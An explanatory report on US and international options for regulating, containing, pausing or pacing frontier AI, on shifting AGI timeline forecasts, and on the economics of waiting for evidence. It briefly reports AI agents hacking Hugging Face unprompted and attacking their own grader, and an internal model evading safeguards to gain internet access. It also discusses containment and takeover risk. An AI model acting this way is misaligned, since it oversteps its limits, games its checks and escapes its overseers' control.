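# Regulating, containing or stopping advanced AI when its arrival date is uncertain

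## Three responses to advanced AI and how they differ

Governments and companies can respond to rapidly improving artificial intelligence by regulating its development, containing the systems and keeping them from spreading, or stopping the work. At the start of December 2026 the United States, home to many of the leading developers, had not settled on any of these responses. On 30 November the heads of two of those companies asked for limits on their own products. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. No federal statute set such limits, and the accord that the leading companies had signed with President Trump in September was voluntary.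 AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. Nobody knew how long Congress had to act, because forecasts of when AI will surpass people at most intellectual work differ by decades.

### The technology and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and "frontier AI" covers those models and the few companies that build them. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so legislators need a more stable definition when they assign legal duties. A draft federal bill of June 2026 placed its duties on developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

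Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Pretraining, in which the model works through a large body of data and acquires its basic abilities, is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The result is the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy, and those copies cannot be recalled.

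AI companies also use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, which is called automated AI research. This could grow into recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors. People use the phrase both for the full form, which happens without human involvement, and for a partial form in which humans are still involved. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that he said in November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention. The two statements are consistent if the September one refers to the partial form.

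How far the partial form has gone depends on the measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code volume is a poor proxy for progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

Most of the argument is about three harms. Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it in time. In a mild case in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei notes that nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and that they also tried to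 hack the program grading their performance. Concentration of power means that a government or company uses AI to gain or entrench power that nobody else can check.

Amodei (2026), in *Dospívání technologie*, the Czech translation of his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as risks, along with economic upheaval and indirect effects that spread faster than society can adapt. The June draft legislation was narrower. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, where a model helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. That definition covers misuse and loss of control but not concentration of power. Some remedies for the first two risks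 could make the third worse, because a rule that permits only two or three developers also reduces the competition they face.

### Regulating, containing, stopping and pacing

Regulating means letting development continue under binding conditions. A company must test its models, allow audits or get permission before continuing. A promise the company can withdraw at will does not count as regulation, and neither does the September accord.

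Containing advanced AI can mean two different things. The first is guarding against the system itself by keeping it within set boundaries, which engineers do by cutting it off from the internet, monitoring what it does and keeping the means to shut it down. The second is guarding against other people by keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, for instance by protecting a model's weights or restricting the sale of chips that a rival would need. A company could keep its own model perfectly within its boundaries and still lose the weights to a thief. A country could also deny chips to every rival and still see a domestic system escape its developer's control. One measure can occasionally serve both purposes. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal, and isolation of that kind could also make it harder for a model to escape.

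Stopping means ending frontier development, either for a time (a pause) or until stated conditions hold (a halt or prohibition). Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that began its campaign in early December, wants to halt all frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence alone. The scope of their ban depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The term usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A ban with that wording would take effect much earlier than one based on the usual definition.

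Pacing lies between regulating and stopping. It means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without ending it. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* defines it in much the same way in its introduction, and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Ordinary regulation often slows companies down too, so the definition needs a test that separates deliberate delay from incidental delay. One usable test is whether the rule would still do its job if it took no time. An audit would still be good if an inspector could finish it overnight, but a waiting period works only by causing delay.

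The border between pacing and stopping is less stable. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* attributes to Amodei a checkpoint system in which a developer whose model reaches a set level of ability would have to show that the model is safe in specified respects before training it further or deploying it. OpenAI's essay asks for something similar at successive thresholds. Such a checkpoint paces developers if they can produce the evidence in a few months, but stops them if nobody knows how to produce it. The people who write the rule may not know which effect it will have until a model reaches the threshold.

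### Four questions to ask of any measure

The research literature tends to sort proposals by legal instrument. The review *Advanced AI Governance*, for example, lists temporary and permanent pauses, licensing regimes, safety practices inside companies and controls on the inputs to AI. To compare what measures do, it is more useful to ask what each one restricts, whom it binds, what triggers it and what ends it.

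A measure can restrict a model's training, internal use, release or spread, and this choice determines which harms it can address. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Such a review can catch a model that would help outsiders build weapons, but it does not address the risks from a model that its developer keeps in-house and uses to develop the next one.

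A person's opinion of a measure can reverse depending on whom it binds. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That objection applies to a pause by one company or one country. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would also count against a universal pause, and the two men disagree outright on both.

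The trigger for a response may be an amount of compute, a measured ability, an accident or an official's judgement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official can respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, but a company cannot plan around an official's judgement as it can around a numerical threshold.

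How a restriction ends gets the least attention in public debate, although it separates a pause from a prohibition. A restriction can end after a set time, when a condition is proven to hold, or when whoever imposed it decides to lift it. The Sanders–Casar ban does not provide for an end.

### Four hard cases

These questions do not settle every classification. The four measures below all resist a single label.

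| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for chips | Spread of computing power | Exporters and chip makers | A controlled chip bound for a listed country or customer | Repeal by the government |
| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Internal use | One company, or every frontier developer if it becomes law | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | A set number of days |
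| A company's suspension of its own training run | Training | That company | An incident or the company's own judgement | The company's own judgement |
| Treaty cap on training compute | Training above a set size | Signatory states and, through them, developers | A planned run that would exceed the cap | Amendment or withdrawal |

The purpose of an export licence is containment, though it looks like regulation because sellers ask permission and trade continues. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. It doesn't restrict what American developers train at home, but it imposes pacing from abroad on Chinese developers that cannot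 get the chips another way.

It is safer to classify a measure by what it restricts in practice than by its legal instrument. Export controls are a tool for limiting spread, but they halted a release in June, when the government imposed them on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw public access to both. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month, though Lau and colleagues report that it reserved the right to reconsider.

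The waiting period, during which developers keep a new model out of one kind of work, is a clearer case of pacing, though it borrows its method from containing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. This is not regulation, because it binds only Anthropic, but Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that under his proposal an agency could extend the wait and safety research would be exempt.

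Amodei's offer may not slow development much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares frontier development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver needs to stop, and that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can continue the research while the new one is held back.

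Suspending a training run can pause one company's work without pausing frontier development across the industry. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got past its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Its competitors carried on, and OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest, without an incident prompting the delay, and continued smaller-scale research. For the industry as a whole, both decisions count as weak pacing, and they become a full pause only if the other frontier developers join.

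A treaty cap on training compute can either pace AI development or stop it, depending on how the cap compares with the largest existing training run. A cap well above that run leaves developers room to grow, while one at or below it ends the building of larger models. Even then, capabilities would creep upward as developers found ways to get more out of the same computation. Keep the Future Human, a proposal to close off the most powerful systems, gives 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP as an example limit for training. The rules for counting compute matter as much as the number. Under this proposal, a developer who adapts an existing model must count the compute that went into the original, and one who trains a small model on a large model's output must count the compute for both. Without such rules, a company could split one big run into several that each fall under the cap.

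Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He suggests a treaty that would set an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares this limit with the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The comparison suits pacing AI development better than stopping it, because SALT limited the arsenals but did not eliminate them.

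### Combining the responses and taking them in order

Few serious proposals rely on only one response. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan House bill, would combine regulation with containment by requiring companies to maintain the means of suspending or shutting down their advanced systems. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with a power to stop, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a reworked version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Amodei's programme draws on everything discussed so far, with risk assessments and outside testing, a waiting period, a power for regulators to block a dangerous training run, and tighter controls on chip exports to China. The export controls support the rest of the plan because a country that slows its own developers loses some of its lead unless it also holds back its rivals.

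The order of the responses can also vary. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, would stop first and regulate afterwards, because he thinks Congress moves slowly and a pause would give it time to write good law. OpenAI's scheme reverses this order. Development continues until a model reaches a threshold, then stops until its developer has shown that the safeguards are sufficient. Both approaches can be corrected later, because legislators can lift a pause or tighten a licence. Containing the spread of a capability, however, has to come before release, because once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can still restrict what people do with them but can no longer decide who has them.

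## How forecasts of advanced AI change the time available to act

A government that wants a rule in force before a dangerous model exists has to estimate when the model will arrive and how long the rule will take to make. Between April 2025 and November 2026, some of the best-known AI forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI later by several years and then earlier again. Some people changed their plans as the evidence changed, but others who saw the same evidence did not.

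### Timelines and planning horizons

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is most useful as a probability distribution that gives some chance to each coming year and some to the possibility that AI never reaches that level. A planning horizon is the period within which a planner chooses to have measures ready. That choice depends on the timeline, how much harm would follow from being late, and what would be lost by being early, so two governments could agree on the timeline and still choose different horizons.

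The median of a forecast is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, so a measure that is ready on that date has an even chance of being late. The median also does not show how widely the forecast is spread. Brendan Halstead is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. In August 2026 he gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to replace the leading AI company's software engineers by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. On those figures, a rule that took effect in January 2030 would have a 60% chance of being late and a 20% chance of being at least five years early.

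Newspapers have also confused the median with the mode, the most likely year. When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, The Guardian and others reported that it had pushed back its predictions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that these articles compared the mode of the old forecast with other measures from newer ones, including medians. The old mode was earlier than the old medians because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, so the comparison exaggerated the change. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that its forecasts could become less certain if progress slowed, since the remaining probability would spread over more years.

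Another reason not to treat these dates as fixed is that, since August, the group's forecasts have assumed development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the chance that a government slows it down, though a government reading them may be considering doing so.

### What the forecasts predict and how they moved

Two forecasts can look contradictory because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project's nearest milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build. A company that had one would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The hardest milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all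 cognitive tasks and is what the group means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). A law on automated AI research would need to be ready by the time the automated coder or the superhuman researcher arrives, whereas there might be somewhat longer to prepare a programme for people who lose office jobs.

Both of the group's lead forecasters moved their dates much earlier over the long run. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Eli Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. By then, Kokotajlo's had risen to 2028. Both moved their dates later during the rest of 2025. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and Lifland cited corrections to the group's model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its author's estimate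 of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress.

In 2026 the forecasts stopped moving later and began moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved both men's forecasts for the automated coder forward by well over a year. Lifland's new median of mid-2030 was close to the 2030 he had given in April 2025 for a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. The August update changed little. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

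| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the November 2026 update | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
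| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the date in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In 2020, Lifland had given 2041 for the weaker milestone. Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in 2050, because a company with such a researcher could use it to build better AI quickly.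 Someone who expects both dates would have to explain why the remaining progress would take 23 years.

### The evidence behind the revisions

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project relied most on a chart from METR. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed, and records how long the people took. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, or eightfold growth a year.

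To turn this trend into a date for the automated coder, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon the coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. So perhaps a third of his revision came from this change of judgement, and the rest from faster measured progress and other adjustments.

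By August, the AI Futures Project was calling this method's weaknesses huge, since nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder or whether any finite one did. It added two other estimates. One used the revenue of AI companies, although the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already acknowledged that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI. The other, which it gave the most weight, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple form of this estimate assumes that the uplift minus one, which is zero when there is no speed-up, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

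The result is sensitive to the starting value. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey in April, and starting from 4 brings the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study whose authors thought it was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. The group's three methods gave similar dates, which reassured Kokotajlo, though the group admitted that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

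Statisticians have found problems with the METR chart itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose at all. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth may have come from this range, where longer tasks were barely harder. METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set contained too few long tasks.

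On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. These results matter because many forecasts treat "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, as the last thing that AI companies need people for. Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers.

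In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart implies, because real work is messier than a test. He also finds that the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. However, he uses little or no data from Anthropic, whose progress prompted the November revisions and which had not published comparable figures.

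Those revisions drew mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the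 recent pace look faster by comparison.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

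Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then projected the trend forward in several simple ways, most of which predicted a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027, and a later date once they added an estimate for May. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several use data or self-reports from the same company.

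Using different data would have made the result much less surprising. Bot Mutiny reports that the overall acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that too, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would explain the gap. The November forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but they depend on this unresolved question more than the forecasters' confidence suggests.

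### What lead times do to a forecast

How much this matters to a legislator depends on lead time, the time from starting work on a measure to the day it can be enforced. For a law, this includes drafting and passing it, writing the detailed rules and hiring qualified inspectors. The EU AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. The table below assumes that work on a rule starts in January 2027 and compares three lead times with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for the automated coder and the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI.

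| Lead time | Rule ready | Median of mid-2028 | Median of mid-2030 | Median of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | January 2028 | 6 months early | 2.5 years early | About 22 years early |
| Three years | January 2030 | 1.5 years late | 6 months early | About 20 years early |
| Five years | January 2032 | 3.5 years late | 1.5 years late | About 18 years early |

Someone who accepts the 2050 date can take five years to make a rule and still have it ready in time. With the mid-2028 date, only the one-year rule is ready in time, and although it would be "6 months early", the chance that AI arrives before it is still not far below half. If the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, all three rules come too late.

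Work on a rule that takes three years to prepare would have had to start in mid-2025 for the rule to be ready by mid-2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland were then moving their forecasts of advanced AI later, so a government that followed their median dates would have seen less reason to hurry. A planner who wanted, say, a 90% chance of being ready in time would have started well before the medians moved.

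The time it takes to recognise a danger also delays any rule that waits for a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, even with unusually deep access to the company's data. An agency with less access might take longer.

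Governments can close the gap by using powers they already have. In June the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls, without a new statute. Governments can also delay the arrival date. The six waits of 60 to 90 days discussed earlier would add 12 to 18 months at most, which could be just enough for the three-year rule to be in place in time under the mid-2028 forecast. However, passing the law that imposes the waits would also take time.

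### Who changed plans and who did not

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave up on rules that only require companies to disclose what they do. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have forced companies to spend their effort on the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work.

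He now wanted independent experts to test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He compared the system to American aircraft regulation.

Amodei wrote that people like him had long suspected where AI was heading, and that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for another year or two. He described a change in the evidence available to everyone else, above all the cybersecurity risks that Claude Mythos Preview had exposed, but did not say that his own forecast had changed. He thought that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology, and that Congress can need several years to act. Even so, he advised against regulating for dangers that had not yet emerged,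 though five months later he was asking for a mandatory waiting period between models.

Others had planned for an early arrival before the evidence became so public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) what developers should do if they had only a few years. He favoured steps that do not depend on a research breakthrough, such as securing model weights. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that some preparations could not wait until AI could help with them. Both plans remained reasonable when the median forecasts moved to later dates that year, because they required only a substantial chance of early arrival, which a median of 2030 or 2035 still allows.

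The November evidence led to more drastic advice. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

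The same blogger changed his own forecast only slightly. He had already believed what the companies said about their internal progress, and asks why others needed METR to confirm it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. Naam resists the revisions because of the gap between tests and real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows why more test results are unlikely to settle the argument. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still think AI will take a long time, because they do not think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI very well. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. A higher score might not persuade someone who holds Mechanize's view, but evidence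 that AI can choose good research projects without help might.

### How much weight short timelines deserve

Some planners give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. They multiply the probability of each scenario by the difference that a little extra effort would make in it. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving later, and extra effort makes three times as much difference in the early scenario. The early scenario scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early scenario gets 0.6 out of 1.4, or 43% of the weight.

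If early arrival has probability *p* and effort counts *m* times as much in that scenario, the scenario's share of the weight is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). At a 20% probability, the share reaches half when effort counts four times as much. The share also depends a good deal on the probability. With a threefold multiplier, someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance should give it 14% of the weight, and someone who gives it a 50% chance should give it 75%.

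The multiplier may be above one because few people are prepared for an early arrival, so each additional person makes more difference. If AI arrives later, more people will be working on the problem, they will know more, and they will have time to correct mistakes. But the multiplier can also fall below one, because some work cannot be finished before an early arrival. If effort counts half as much in the early scenario, that scenario's share drops to 11%. For a five-year rule that starts in January 2027, the multiplier is close to zero if AI arrives in 2028.

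This means no single multiplier can apply to all AI policy. Better protection for model weights could help a great deal in 2027, while a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would have no effect by then. The argument supports moving extra effort into measures with short lead times, but not rushing slow measures that would arrive too late anyway. The 43% in the example is a share of effort, not a forecast.

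The calculation leaves out false alarms, which can do serious harm. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027, and complained that it was unclear what probability the company attached to it. The prediction looks less far-fetched after METR's November report, but it could still easily turn out wrong. Officials who acted on it might then ignore the next warning. A forecaster who gives early arrival a 20% chance can honestly say that it probably won't happen, but the newspaper coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that many readers will remember a date and consider the forecast wrong if that date passes without advanced AI. This is a good reason to justify urgent measures by the size of the risk, and to choose ones that would still be useful if AI arrived later, such as incident reporting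 and better security.

Planning for short timelines can also take resources from work that takes many years, such as training inspectors, building an international agency or doing basic research on how to control AI. thezvi, who wants much more urgency, says that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A five-year project started in January 2027 would finish in January 2032. On Halstead's August figures, which predate the November revision, the chance that even the automated coder would arrive after that date was between 20% and 40%. Waiting until the end of 2028 to see whether the early forecasts come true would delay the project's completion to the end of 2033.

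## When waiting for evidence is worth its risk

Officials who delay a rule will know more when they decide, and economists have a method for valuing that knowledge. They developed it in the 1970s for projects such as roads through forests, where a government had to choose before it knew what it would destroy. The method can favour either side in the dispute over AI, depending largely on whether a warning would come in time and whether anyone can learn about the danger without first creating it.

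### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a dam would earn 1 in its first decade and then either earn 10 more or lose 8, with equal probability, and nobody will know which until the decade is over. Building now is worth 2 on average. A government that waits gives up the first 1 but can decide not to build if the dam would lose money, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. It should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

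If the government learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would be worth only 1. The chance to learn adds the other 4, a gain that Arrow and Fisher (1974) called quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

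Waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the chance to learn can be valuable and still be worth less than the benefits of going ahead. If the dam earned 5 in its first decade, building now would be worth 6 and the government should build.

The argument seems to favour caution about AI, since nobody can recall a published model, but a law can also be hard to undo. Developers that moved abroad to avoid a rule might not return after Congress repealed it, and companies that had adapted to the rule might lobby to keep it.

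*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models the irreversible cost of a policy together with the irreversible harm from pollution. In one example, a government can spend $2 billion to end a source of pollution, with an expected benefit of $2.5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore favours acting now. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton does 50% less or 50% more harm than it now expects, and waiting for that information is worth $87 million more than acting now. Acting now becomes the better choice by $162 million if the pollution disperses half as quickly, or by $98 million if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it.

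A rule on AI that expires unless Congress renews it needs less evidence than one that nobody expects Congress to repeal. The economist Charles Sims counts political inflexibility among the things that make a policy hard to undo, and notes that the irreversibility of policy often matters more than the irreversibility of environmental damage. That may not hold for AI, because the harm from the worst outcome could far exceed any cost of compliance.

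Pindyck also found that making the future harm more uncertain, without changing its average, raised the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. Only the good outcome mattered, because if the harm turned out to be high, the government could still adopt the policy in year ten and prevent further damage. This result needs even more care when applied to AI, because a catastrophe caused by AI might leave no chance to act afterwards. A model of AI policy therefore has to include the possibility that the warning comes too late.

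### A warning that may come too late

In this example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI models is catastrophically dangerous (*p* = 0.1). Restricting those models costs 10 (*c*) and fully prevents the catastrophe, which would cost 1,000 (*D*). The government can restrict them now, or wait and restrict them only after a warning. A warning comes only if the danger is real, and it comes in time with probability *q*.

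Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. The expected cost of waiting is

*p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*D*]

If the chance of a timely warning, *q*, is 0.95, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 5.95. That is less than the 10 it costs to act now, so waiting is better. If *q* is 0.8, the expected cost of waiting is 20.8, and acting now is better. The two costs are equal when *q* = (*pD* − *c*) / [*p*(*D* − *c*)], or about 0.91.

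The government can also spend 1 on preparation, such as drafting the rule and hiring inspectors before it restricts anything, so that it can respond faster to a warning.

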